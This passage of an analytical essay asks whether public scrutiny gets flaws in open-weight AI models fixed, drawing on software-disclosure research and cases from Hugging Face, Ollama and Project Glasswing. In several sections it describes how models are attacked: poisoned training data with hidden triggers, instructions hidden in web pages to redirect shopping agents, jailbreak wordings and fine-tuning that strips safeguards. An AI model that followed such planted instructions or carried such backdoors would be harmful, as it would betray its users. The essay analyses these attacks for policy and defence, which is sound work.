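Models are also hard to patch. Most software security patches change a few lines of code. Methods that alter a model without retraining it from scratch, such as fine-tuning and unlearning (an attempt to remove particular knowledge), are unreliable and sometimes only hide the problem better. Zingg and colleagues think the only way to be certain the problem is gone is to retrain the model from scratch. Even then, there is no equivalent of an app store to distribute the new version, and it may break what users built by fine-tuning the old one.

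The third difference is that the people harmed by a model may not be the people running it. Zingg and colleagues imagine someone who gets past a model's refusals and learns how to make a biological weapon. The victims never used the model, the attacker won't install an update, and the honest users who do install it make nobody safer. The last difference is that nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, and there is too much training data to inspect closely. This also hinders attackers, since someone who wants to plant a fault can't be sure what it will do.

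Being able to reproduce a model helps people judge whether to trust its developer, and so how much to worry about hidden backdoors. It makes almost no difference to GLM-5.3's skill at breaking into networks, which Irregular established by running the model. When a capability is already known, the obstacles are that models are hard to patch and that attackers won't install the patch. The second would remain even if researchers completely solved the first. A perfect method for removing a capability would be very valuable to a developer before release, but after release the few people who wanted to misuse the model could keep using the original version.

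Zingg and colleagues do find cases where openness helps. Some models on Hugging Face's site come with malicious code in the scripts that load them. The many-eyes argument applies to this code because reviewers can read it, and the people it endangers, those who download the model, want it removed. Researchers also learned much of what they know about attacks on language models by studying open ones, and then applied it to closed ones. A flaw that someone finds in an open model may therefore end up fixed in a closed one, whose developer can change every copy. Zingg and colleagues conclude that no simple rule for or against openness fits every model and every user.

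### Whether "flaw" was the right word

Complaining that nobody can patch a capability is odd, because people may want the capability. No maker wants its browser to overwrite its own memory, but a model's maker, a security consultant and a criminal may all want the model to be able to find its way into a network. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the model that Irregular tested, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 could not have helped Hugging Face if someone had already removed that capability.

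Definitions of "vulnerability" don't settle whether a dangerous capability counts as one. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for a system of reporting faults in AI, defines a vulnerability as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". That is broad enough to include a dangerous capability, but it also includes ordinary objects such as a kitchen knife.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' policies on reporting vulnerabilities, collected 140 mentions of vulnerabilities specific to AI. About 36 per cent concerned things that the product does by its nature, such as generating content, and harmful or insecure output came up 22 times. The companies differed more over whether to accept these reports than other reports. A company may tell a volunteer who reports a dangerous capability that this is what the product does.

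If we accept the objection that capabilities are not flaws, Linus's Law doesn't apply to them, because it is a claim about bugs, and the comparison with open-source software loses its point. To that extent the objection helps critics of open release. But it also makes their case harder, because a capability, unlike a bug, can be useful to many people. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls AI models "a powerful dual-use cybersecurity tool". Critics must show not only that no one can take such a tool back but also that it does more harm than good, which is more difficult to establish and which the five steps don't address.

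A failed safeguard in a released model is a flaw by anyone's definition, because the developer trained the model to refuse and it doesn't. Outsiders can find such failures, and the developer can train a sturdier version. But the same five steps apply, because the people who got past the refusals won't install the sturdier version. The argument therefore holds whether or not the problem is called a flaw, as long as the operator likes the model as it is.

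### AI, or control of the copies

A better objection is that none of this is peculiar to AI. OpenAI has released both hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own machines, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two cases.

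In the GPT-4o case, scrutiny by outsiders led to a fix for everyone within one company's decision, and the users didn't have to do anything. Software shows the same split. The owner of a website repairs it for all visitors at once, while the maker of a browser has to wait for people to update. There are really two questions, who controls the copies and whom the problem endangers, and they combine like this:

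| | The problem endangers the operator or user | The problem endangers other people |
|---|---|---|
| The maker runs every copy | A website with a flaw: the maker repairs it for everyone | A hosted model that helps with break-ins: the developer can restrict it for everyone |
| Operators run their own copies | A browser with a flaw: each operator who updates is safe | An open-weight model that helps with break-ins: attackers keep the copies they have |

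Patching fails only in the bottom right-hand case, which isn't unique to AI. A password-cracking program published 20 years ago also falls into it, and security professionals have long dealt with such tools. So the objection is correct, because the difficulty comes from giving attackers their own copy of something useful, whether or not it is a neural network.

AI changes how useful the copy is and how long it stays useful. An attack program written for one flaw becomes less useful as operators patch that flaw. A model that writes and repairs its own attack scripts, as GLM-5.3 did in Irregular's tests, can be used against another flaw. A developer may also publish a model before anyone has discovered what it can do, whereas the author of a password cracker knows what it does.

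*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) contends that if control is what matters, the argument should also apply to closed models whenever control fails. Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and in one experiment, fine-tuning removed the safeguards from both the open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo. On this view, restricting open weights addresses one route to removing safeguards without fixing the underlying weakness.

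The experiment shows that hosting alone doesn't make a model safe, but an altered model is easier to deal with when it is hosted. The company can inspect the data that customers submit for fine-tuning, and if it closes an account or switches the feature off, the customer also loses the altered model. With Llama 2, the person who altered the model keeps it. Discovering an attack is therefore more useful for a hosted model, where the company can still act on it, even if the first attack succeeds in both cases.

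Theft and leaks are a bigger problem for the distinction. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but within about a week anyone could download them from the internet. Seger and colleagues expected such leaks to be frequent, since the weights fit in a fairly small file that people can share without a trace. A developer can recall a closed model only while it controls every copy of the weights.

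Control can also hurt people who mean no harm. In 2026 the US government temporarily imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and access to them stopped. A security team abroad that depended on either one would have lost it for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Whoever can withdraw a dangerous model from everyone at once can also withdraw a useful one, and may use that power badly.

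Restricting a hosted model protects less once a comparable open model exists, because the restriction stops people who depend on the hosted model but not an attacker who can run GLM-5.3. Rescorla thinks that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is no longer practical, since they can turn to open models that are already powerful enough for many purposes, and that policy should concentrate on the effects of the misuse.

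## The case for sorting findings by who would want the fix

People who praise public scrutiny usually have in mind a fault that everyone running the program wants fixed, while critics of open-weight models usually picture an attacker who likes the model as it is. Both can be right about their own examples. A third group, which includes Nobel and colleagues, thinks the many-eyes argument works for some findings about models and fails for others. Nobel and colleagues think the comparison with open-source software holds "to some extent", but they call misuse a bigger danger than faults in a model's design. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, similarly advised the US government that open-weight models bring some of the benefits of open-source software, with important distinctions.

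This doesn't much help someone who has found something alarming in a model and needs to know whether publishing it is likely to get it fixed.

### Harms the operator wants and harms it doesn't

In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source* (2024), Jack Cable and Aeva Black, who worked on open-source software at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sort cases by whether the operator intends a harm or wants to prevent it. An operator who uses a model to attack computer systems or to make sexual images of people without their consent intends the harm. A company that runs critical infrastructure does not want a security hole in the model it depends on.

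Cable and Black think unwanted harms are easier to deal with, because a developer can build protections into the model and the operator has no reason to remove them. They expect malicious operators to get around many protections, and suggest countering them by keeping certain material out of the training data of widely distributed models, supporting victims of abuse, and writing ordinary software so that the most common attacks don't work on it. They also argue that unwanted harms deserve equal attention, though malicious operators have dominated the debate.

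The complaint is fair, but the division leaves out operators who neither seek a harm nor try to prevent it. A letting agency, for example, might screen tenants with a model that marks down applicants with foreign names. The agency doesn't intend this and may never notice, and the applicants who lose the flat don't know why. Even when a fix exists, the operator has to want it enough to install it, and an operator who means no harm may still not be motivated enough to do so.

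The table below applies these questions to eight things an outsider might find in or around an open-weight model. The entries are judgements, and several depend on the operator.

| Finding | Whom it harms | Does the operator want a fix? | Does a fix exist? | Does it reach the copies that matter? | Who gains from publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code shipped with a model file | Whoever loads the file | Yes | Yes: remove the file | New downloads, yes; victims must clean their own machines | Mostly defenders |
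| A bug in the software that runs models | The operator and people whose data it handles | Yes | Yes: an ordinary patch | Yes, as operators update | Defenders, if the patch comes first |
| A planted hidden trigger | The operator and its customers | Yes | Sometimes; otherwise the operator can change models | Yes, if operators hear of it | Mostly defenders |
| Weakness to instructions hidden in documents | The operator or user | Yes | Partly | Yes, where operators add limits | Both sides |
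| Biased or false answers | Users and the people the answers concern | Usually, if it notices | Partly | Operators who adopt it | Mostly defenders |
| Memorised personal data | The people in the data | Often indifferent | Partly | Not those of people who want the data | Both sides |
| Refusals that are easily bypassed | The operator or outsiders | Honest ones, yes; attackers, no | Partly | Honest operators' copies only | Both sides |
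| A dangerous capability | Mostly outsiders | Attackers, no; others often want the skill too | Doubtful after release | No | Depends on what each side already knew |

### Files and programs around the model

The many-eyes argument is strongest for malicious code. Many developers save models in Pickle, a format that can contain code, which runs when someone loads the file. The security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face whose files connected the user's computer to an attacker's.

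Hugging Face scans for such files, but its scanner, Picklescan, hadn't flagged these two, probably because whoever made them had compressed them in an unusual format. ReversingLabs then found a second gap, in that the scanner checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, whereas a computer loading the file carries out its instructions as it reads them. An attacker could therefore put malicious instructions at the start and damage the file further on. ReversingLabs tested this by adding one byte near the end of a harmless file of its own. The scanner stopped with an error and missed the dangerous functions, which still ran when the file was loaded.

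ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed its scanner to catch threats in damaged files. Screenshots suggest the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than a working attack, so the delay may have done little harm. The scanner also relies on a list of dangerous functions, and researchers at another company, Checkmarx, had already found functions missing from it.

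A year later the same site had a more serious case. On 7 May 2026 a security company found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

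The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thinks someone almost certainly inflated these numbers, because 657 of the accounts that liked it had usernames matching one of two auto-generated patterns. So a popular model may have had no more reviewers than an obscure one, and in this case the apparent popularity was part of the deception.

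Hugging Face took the repository down, which protected everyone who hadn't yet downloaded it but didn't help people who had already run the script on Windows. HiddenLayer advised them to wipe the machine and replace every password stored on it. This is unpleasant work, but they have every reason to do it once they learn what happened, and the attacker can't stop them by keeping a copy of the repository.

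The programs that run models also have ordinary software flaws. *Probllama*, by the security company Wiz, describes an easily exploited flaw in Ollama, a popular open-source program for running models on one's own computer. The flaw let an attacker run commands on an Ollama server. Wiz reported it on 5 May 2024, and Ollama's maintainers wrote a fix within four hours and released a patched version on 8 May, according to The Stack. On 10 June, Wiz still found many servers exposed to the internet and running a vulnerable version.

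Another Ollama flaw took longer to fix. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes how anyone who could reach a server could extract data from its memory with three requests and no password. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed to the internet. The cause resembles the missing length check in the volunteer's browser. A model file lists where each block of weights begins and how large it is. Ollama did not check those figures against the size of the file, so false figures could make it read past the end into memory that held other data. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, the fix checks the figures before reading.

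Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* gives the order of events. Dor Attias, a researcher at Cyera, reported the flaw on 2 February 2026, and Ollama sent back a fix on 25 February. The next day he warned that operators would remain exposed if Ollama released the fix without marking it as a security update. Two requests to MITRE for a CVE number, on 2 and 26 March, got no response. Another organisation, Echo, assigned one on 28 April and published the entry on 1 May.

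The fix took 23 days, and the public entry took another nine weeks. An operator who saw only a routine update in those weeks had little reason to hurry. This was a failure to inform people who would have wanted to know, and a more prominent warning could have helped. But warning an attacker that his downloaded model can break into networks would only encourage him.

### Faults inside the model

Repairs to faults in a model's weights are harder to document, and much of the evidence on hidden triggers comes from experiments. Zingg and colleagues give the example of an engineer who poisons a model's training data so that the model is more likely to write code with security holes. A software company using the model would be the victim and would want the fault fixed.

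Whether the company can remove the fault depends on how the fault got there. Someone may have altered a clean model and published it on a page that looks like the developer's. The company can detect this by comparing the file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) with the original's, and then download the original. This fixes the fault completely and takes almost no effort, though not all users know to compare hashes.

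If the poison was in the developer's own training data, there may be no clean original model. A few bad documents can be enough to poison a model, and an attacker can encrypt the harmful material so that the model decodes it only when the trigger appears. Theorists have shown that someone could plant a trigger that nobody can detect by examining the weights. Detection is somewhat more promising in practice. Some detectors prompt the model and others examine its weights. Zingg and colleagues report that both approaches are effective, though they often fail on poisoning that needs no trigger phrase. Openness is an advantage here, because only people with the weights can use detectors that examine them.

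Cable and Black suggested that a developer could train a model in a publicly verifiable way, so that outsiders could gain confidence that it had no backdoors. Nobody can yet do this for the largest models. But a company that learns of a backdoor's trigger can stop using the model, even if nobody can repair the weights.

Instructions hidden in documents also work against the person using the model. Zingg and colleagues imagine a seller who hides text on a product page so that people's shopping agents, programs that let a model buy things for them, choose a more expensive product. No complete fix exists, since models still have trouble telling their user's instructions from a stranger's. But besides changing the weights, the shopper can make the agent ask before it spends money or restrict it to a few shops, and she has good reason to do both.

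Publishing such a weakness also helps attackers, sometimes against people who never chose an open model. Attacks developed with access to a model's weights can be stronger than those developed only by sending prompts. Zingg and colleagues report that successful attacks can also work on other models, including some unrelated ones. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about closed models. Because developers monitor the use of closed models, an attacker may find it easier to look for a flaw in a similar open model first. The owner of a shopping assistant that runs on a closed model may then need the fix. If the developer can write one, she will usually get it without doing anything, because the developer runs the model.

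The closest thing to a documented fix for biased and false answers is OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering version of GPT-4o, which worked because OpenAI was running every copy. Nobel and colleagues think an operator that finds a deep fault in a downloaded model may have to ask the original developer to deal with it, much as it would with a closed model. Even if the developer publishes a better version, products built on the old one keep its faults until their makers switch.

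Self-interest is a less reliable motive for fixes here than with malicious code. A newspaper that summarises court cases with a model wants false statements removed, because readers complain and lawyers write letters. The letting agency has less reason to look for bias against people it turns away. An outsider could still help by testing the model and publishing the result, which would give rejected applicants something to show a journalist or a court. The agency might then want the fix to protect itself, so publication can give an operator a motive as well as information.

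### The bank and the fraudster

Ways around a model's refusals are harder to sort because the same weakness can be a problem for one person running the model and useful to another. Suppose a bank uses an open-weight model to answer customers, and a stranger finds a wording that gets past its refusals, makes the chatbot write a guide to stealing cars, and posts a screenshot. The bank wants this fixed before anyone else tries it.

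A fraudster runs the same model on his own computer to write messages that impersonate the bank. He tries the wording from the screenshot, and it works for him too. A more robust version from the developer would stop the chatbot from embarrassing the bank, but the fraudster won't install it, so the bank's customers would be as exposed to his messages as before.

Cable and Black can handle this case because they classify harms by the operator's intention, and here there are two operators. But sorting a finding in this row requires asking whose copy of the model is at issue. Anyone deciding whether to publish the wording has to consider both the bank and the fraudster.

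The wording may be less useful to the fraudster than it seems, because he has the weights and can fine-tune the refusals away, which is more reliable. It is more useful to people who want to misuse a copy that somebody else runs, such as the bank's. Responsible disclosure would therefore make sense for the bank's sake, since it gives the bank time to install a defence and withholds little from the fraudster.

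Published training data raises a similar problem. Zingg and colleagues describe studies in which harmful requests succeeded more often in languages that made up little of the training data. A likely reason is that the model has learned enough of such a language to answer requests but not enough to detect harmful ones. If the data is public, an attacker can look up which languages are scarce, and so can the developer or a bank whose customers speak one of them. Adding safety examples in several languages can reduce the problem, but the bank would have to wait for a new round of training, while an attacker can use the information immediately.

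Attackers don't always run their own copies, either. Kimi K3 is too large for almost anyone's own computer, so a fraudster might buy access to it from a hosting company. If that company installs a version with sturdier refusals, perhaps to protect its reputation or avoid trouble with the police, the fraudster gets that version too. The critics' assumption that hostile users always keep the old model is therefore too strong for very large models. The fraudster could still find a less scrupulous host, or rent computers and load the original weights himself, so the repair would mostly stop people who won't go to that trouble.

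### An address in the weights

Models sometimes memorise parts of their training text. Suppose a leaked customer list containing a woman's home address ended up in the training data, and an outsider finds that the model outputs the address when someone types her name. She has been harmed even if she has never used the model. A shop that uses the model to write product descriptions loses nothing and probably won't look for a fix. The developer can publish a version that is less likely to repeat the address, but copies people have already downloaded will still contain it.

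By the tests in the table, this looks a lot like a dangerous capability. It harms an outsider, the operator has little reason to act, and nobody can recall the copies. Yet nobody built a weapon, and most people running the model mean no harm.

Partial adoption of an update helps the woman more than it would help the victims of a break-in. If 95 per cent of operators install a version that doesn't recite her address, she is a good deal safer from people who come across it by accident or ask the shop's chatbot out of curiosity. Each additional operator that updates reduces that part of the risk, as with a software patch. But a stalker who has kept the original weights can still look her up, however many operators update.

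Prevention before release helps but is incomplete. Zingg and colleagues describe methods that remove sensitive material from training data or make a model less likely to repeat its training data word for word, and call them imperfect. Models can also infer sensitive facts from material most people would consider harmless. A developer could remove the address and still leave enough for the model to work out where she lives.

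Keeping the data secret doesn't solve the problem either, since people have extracted training data from closed models just by asking questions. Publishing the data lets the woman check whether she is in it, but it lets the stalker and a lawyer check too. Zingg and colleagues report that closed data makes it harder to prove what a developer trained on, and that legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less of their data. A developer that allows more scrutiny can thus be easier to sue than one that allows none, which discourages the openness that scrutiny depends on.

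The volunteer can publish a precise report of the browser flaw so that operators know what to repair, but the person who finds the address would repeat the harm by publishing it. If she instead tells the developer privately and publishes only that the model recites customer records, other operators can't easily check whether their own filters catch the address.

### A skill that nobody wants removed

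The ability to find software bugs doesn't fit this scheme well, because a criminal and a hospital's security team would both want to keep it. Google's Big Sleep tool uses AI to find unknown flaws in software, and Bengio and colleagues write that it reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. They add that such tools may help attackers just as well.

So nobody wants the fix, but that doesn't tell us whether to worry. When a model file contained malicious code, everyone except the attacker wanted it removed, so removing it was plainly an improvement. Here the criminal may be using his copy to do harm while the hospital uses its copy to do good, and any change that makes the model better for the hospital also makes it better for the criminal. Whether the skill helps defenders more overall depends on how quickly each side can act on the bugs it finds.

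Cable and Black are optimistic that society can gain from open AI tools that help both defenders and attackers, though they admit that they can't foresee every use. They infer this from how security professionals came to view other tools of this kind. Security professionals argued for decades about publishing them, and by Cable and Black's account the general consensus is that the benefits to defenders outweigh the harm, partly because attackers will often get hold of such tools anyway.

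The precedent of security tools deserves some weight, because people raised the same worries about them as they now raise about models. But those tools still need a reasonably skilled operator, while a model that writes its own attack scripts may be useful to people who could have done little with the tools. This difference doesn't show that Cable and Black are wrong, but it makes the consensus about security tools weaker evidence about models.

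### Sorting before release

Sorting findings helps people decide what to do after they have found something. Hugging Face can remove a malicious file, an operator can update Ollama, and someone who finds an address can keep it out of a public report. Sorting is less useful to a developer deciding whether to publish a model. The developer can't let outsiders correct the model's biased answers while withholding its ability to break into networks, because both are in the same weights. The developer also has to decide before knowing what outsiders will find.

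A count of findings doesn't settle whether a model should be released, because a model could have a hundred faults that its operators are glad to fix and one capability that does more damage than all of them together. This holds even if, as a supporter of openness could argue, most findings will probably be repairable because there are far more ordinary operators than criminals. Cable and Black are right that the repairable faults get too little attention. How much these faults count in favour of release depends partly on how many operators install the fixes. Many servers were still running a vulnerable version of Ollama a month after the patch, which suggests that operators who would want a fix don't always install it.

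## Does a discovered software flaw get fixed for everyone?

Many Ollama operators still hadn't installed the patch a month later, though they had good reason to. Critics of open weights say that discovery protects people from software flaws but not from a model's dangerous capabilities. If discovery often fails to protect people from software flaws too, as in this case, that contrast is weaker. Publishing a flaw might even do more harm than good, since attackers read security announcements and many operators don't act on them.

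In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla weighed the harm from reporting a flaw against the harm from leaving it alone. His conclusion was unwelcome to people who look for flaws, and researchers tested it for more than a decade afterward.

### The cost of reporting and the cost of silence

Rescorla imagines a researcher who is the first to find a flaw in a widely used program. She can tell the maker or keep quiet.

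If the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, the maker announces the flaw and publishes a patch on the same day. Attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement and use it against machines whose operators haven't installed the patch. The attacks increase as word spreads, then decline as operators update or attackers lose interest. The total cost of these break-ins is written *C*pub, for public exploitation.

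If she keeps quiet, there may be no break-ins at all, because nobody else may ever find the flaw. But an attacker might find it, and would then use it in secret with a few associates, at a cost of *C*priv, until somebody noticed a break-in and told the maker. The announcement, the patch and the public attacks would then follow as before. The four possible costs are these:

| | No attacker finds the flaw | An attacker finds it |
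|---|---|---|
| She reports it | *C*pub | *C*pub |
| She keeps quiet | 0 | *C*priv + *C*pub |

If *p* is the chance that an attacker would find the flaw independently, reporting it reduces the expected cost only when

*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

This condition is hard to meet. If the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, she should report only if *p* is above 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80 per cent. Even if they would do just as much damage, she should report only if an attacker is more likely than not to find the flaw.

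Secret attacks could be much worse than public ones because the victims have no patch and no warning. Rescorla accepts that attackers would probably save a secret flaw for valuable targets. But he thinks the secret wouldn't last, since somebody would notice the break-ins or the news would leak, and he cites an estimate of about a month. He also says there was no good data on this, so the size of *C*priv, the harm from secret attacks, is a guess.

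### Does the stock of flaws shrink?

Nobody can observe *p* directly, so Rescorla inferred it from the rate at which people find flaws. He assumed that researchers and attackers find flaws in random order. If a program has an enormous number of flaws, an attacker is very unlikely to find the same one as a researcher. Reporting that flaw then gives attackers information they wouldn't otherwise have had, and fixing it makes the program hardly any safer. If the program has few flaws, each fix makes it noticeably safer, and people should find the remaining flaws more and more slowly.

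Rescorla checked whether the discovery of flaws slowed over time. He used ICAT, an index of known flaws run by the US standards agency NIST, took the programs with the most entries, and worked out when each flaw had first shipped. This left him with 1,391 flaws. He also separately followed two open-source operating system releases, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and two closed ones, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. He found no reliable fall in the rate of discovery in any of the four. When he grouped flaws by the year they first shipped, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear fall.

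All the flaws taken together did show a downward curve, but Rescorla expected that curve to exaggerate the decline, because programs released during the study hadn't been around long enough to have any old flaws. Even so, the curve implied that half the flaws would survive for years. (He gives the half-life as about two and a half years in one place and three and a half in another.)

Rescorla then allowed for the possibility that somebody would eventually find every flaw, which makes *p* equal to 1. Even then, reporting a flaw now may not be worthwhile, because people generally prefer a cost next year to the same cost now. Economists represent this preference with a discount rate. At rates of 3 to 12 per cent a year, a flaw that an attacker will find at some unknown later date has a present cost of 89 to 66 per cent of what it would cost today. Reporting it now is therefore worthwhile only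 if an attacker's discovery is at least 12 per cent worse than a researcher's at the lower rate, or 52 per cent worse at the higher rate, and he doubted that it was.

He concluded that the data didn't show enough benefit to justify the effort spent finding flaws, but he didn't claim to have shown that there was no benefit. He also left out research into new kinds of flaw, as well as flaws that attackers are already using, where a report helps immediately.

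### OpenBSD and the older code

Andy Ozment, then at the University of Cambridge, thought the data was the problem. In his 2005 paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, he explained that ICAT often listed a flaw only against recent versions of a program, even if the flaw was much older, and recorded when the public learned of it, not when someone found it. Makers sometimes work on a flaw for months or years between those two dates. Errors in a flaw's age should have made Rescorla more likely to see a decline, because flaws that look younger than they are seem to have been found sooner. But several kinds of error together can hide a real trend.

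Ozment instead studied the source code of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers put security first. They keep a public record of every change, so he could trace each flaw back to the day someone wrote it. *Milk or Wine* (2006), by Ozment and Schechter, later replaced this analysis with a larger one that followed 15 versions of OpenBSD over seven and a half years.

The researchers counted 140 flaws, of which 87 were already in the version they started from. Reports of those older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model of the decline, they estimated that people had found 67.6 per cent of the original flaws by the end. That implies about 129 flaws at the start and about 42 remaining after seven and a half years of attention from some of the most security-conscious programmers. People took at least 2.6 years to report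 half of the older flaws.

The decline in reported OpenBSD flaws is evidence that finding flaws can reduce the number left, and it is the best support for the many-eyes argument in this group of studies. It has two weaknesses. Nobody recorded how many people were searching or how hard, so fewer reports could mean fewer searchers. Ozment and Schechter also chose OpenBSD because finding no decline there would have been evidence against a decline in other software. Finding one there is much weaker evidence about programs whose developers care less about security.

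Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser, covering 1,630 flaws. They conclude that both programs became less vulnerable with time, although today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. So old code gets safer, but new code adds new flaws.

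### Flaws that two people find

The other way to estimate *p* is to count how often two people find the same flaw. Software makers sometimes receive a second report while they are still working on a patch. Ozment reviewed Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 and contacted people whom Microsoft had credited, to check that they hadn't worked together. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.7 per cent) had been independently reported more than once.

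The largest count comes from Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*. They collected 2,679 serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that many websites use for encryption. At least two parties had reported 340 of these, or 12.7 per cent. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. (These are their revised figures. The first version of the study had higher rates for the two browsers, partly because Google's automatic testing system had reported some of the Chrome flaws to itself.)

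OpenSSL had the lowest rate of double discovery, 3.5 per cent, but this is probably an undercount because it leaves out Heartbleed. That flaw sat in OpenSSL for about two years, in software that supported up to two thirds of web traffic in 2014. A Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so the best-known double discovery isn't among the 340.

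Heartbleed also counts against Rescorla's assumption that people find flaws in no particular order. Nobody had reported it for two years, so two independent discoveries in the same week would be a remarkable coincidence unless something had drawn both parties to the same code. Ozment suggests several things that could draw people to the same code, such as similar tools or news of a new type of flaw that prompts them to look for examples. Rescorla himself acknowledged that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find.

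Herr and colleagues could count a second discovery only if it came before the patch, since hardly anyone reports a flaw that the maker has already fixed. They also missed anyone who didn't report what they found, including attackers. Their figure therefore probably underestimates how often two parties find the same flaw, and it doesn't show how often one of them is an attacker.

A RAND Corporation study of 207 privately held flaws, which RAND considered similar to what a government might hold, found that only 5.8 per cent a year became publicly known through someone else. That is closer to what a spy agency would want to know. Herr and colleagues think the gap between their estimate and RAND's comes largely from the different samples and questions, but they doubt that the true rate is as low as RAND's.

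Ozment was right that rediscovery is too common to ignore, but none of these rates is high enough to satisfy Rescorla's condition easily. If *p* is 12.7 per cent, secret attacks have to cost nearly seven times as much as public ones before reporting is worthwhile. At Android's 21.9 per cent, they have to cost about three and a half times as much. If a flaw stays unreported for ten years, attackers have longer to find it than these studies measured, so the true *p* may be a good deal larger. But the case for reporting depends at least as much on making *C*pub smaller.

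### Waiting for the patch

Rescorla attributed all of *C*pub, the harm from public attacks, to the researcher's report, but those attacks work only on machines without the patch. The number of unpatched machines depends first on how quickly the maker releases a patch. In five of Ozment's 14 Microsoft cases, about six months or more passed between the first report and the patch. In one of them, the first reporter did everything that responsible disclosure asks, but the report protected nobody for more than two years, until Microsoft fixed the flaw. A second person had reported the same flaw ten weeks before the fix.

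Other makers are much quicker. OpenBSD's developers said they could typically write and release a proper fix with about an hour of work. Ozment suggests that a significant part of the difference comes from Microsoft having to test a patch against the many other programs its customers use.

Operators then have to install the patch, and this is hard to measure. Shi and colleagues distinguish six dates in the life of a flaw, from the first release of the faulty version to the installation of the patch. They leave out the installation date because usually only the operator knows it. Earlier research that Rescorla relied on found large numbers of machines still vulnerable months after an announcement. Operators moved faster when the danger was obvious, as when the Code Red worm was spreading.

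Attackers, meanwhile, start using a flaw soon after its announcement and continue long afterward. Rescorla cites a finding by Browne and colleagues that the total number of break-ins using a flaw grows roughly with the square root of the time since its announcement. By that rule, half of the break-ins in the first 100 days happen in the first 25. An operator who takes a month to install the patch has therefore been exposed when break-ins are most frequent, but installing it even after a year still helps.

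The total time machines spend exposed to a flaw depends on how quickly operators install the patch. Suppose 10,000 machines have the flaw, and each day operators patch 1 per cent of those still unpatched. The machines then spend a total of 10,000 ÷ 0.01, or a million, machine-days without the patch. At 5 per cent a day, the total is 200,000. If attackers strike unpatched machines at a steady rate, *C*pub also falls by four fifths.

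The researcher in the earlier example needed *p* to be above 80 per cent, because the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones. With the faster updates, the secret attacks do 1.25 times as much damage as the public ones, and *p* needs to be above only 44 per cent. Her report is now much more likely to do good, although only the operators' speed has changed.

Rescorla similarly recommended putting somewhat less effort into finding flaws and more into recovering from them. He expected more automatic patching to strengthen the case for disclosure, but warned that a fast worm released soon after an announcement could do great damage even to people with automatic updates.

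### More findings than fixes

In all these studies, people found the flaws, and finding them was slow. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations private access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws, so that they could fix their own software before other people had similar models. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects.

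Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that an AI model found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and found that 90.6 per cent were real, although only 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, about one in seven.

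The proportion was even lower for flaws of all severities combined. Anthropic's public dashboard for the same day listed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects, of which 97 had been patched, according to a message on the site of Openwall (2026), an open-source security project.

Anthropic gives three reasons why the count of fixed flaws is low. Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers customarily get 90 days. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count misses them. And there are so few people to do the work that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but if that average covers only patched flaws, it leaves out the slow ones that are still unpatched.

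The first reason has since been tested. Five months into the project, when the 90 days had run out for every flaw reported by May, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's published ledger. Even if all of them were for flaws on the May list, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws on it. The ledger listed another 2,096 flaws as reported but not confirmed as fixed.

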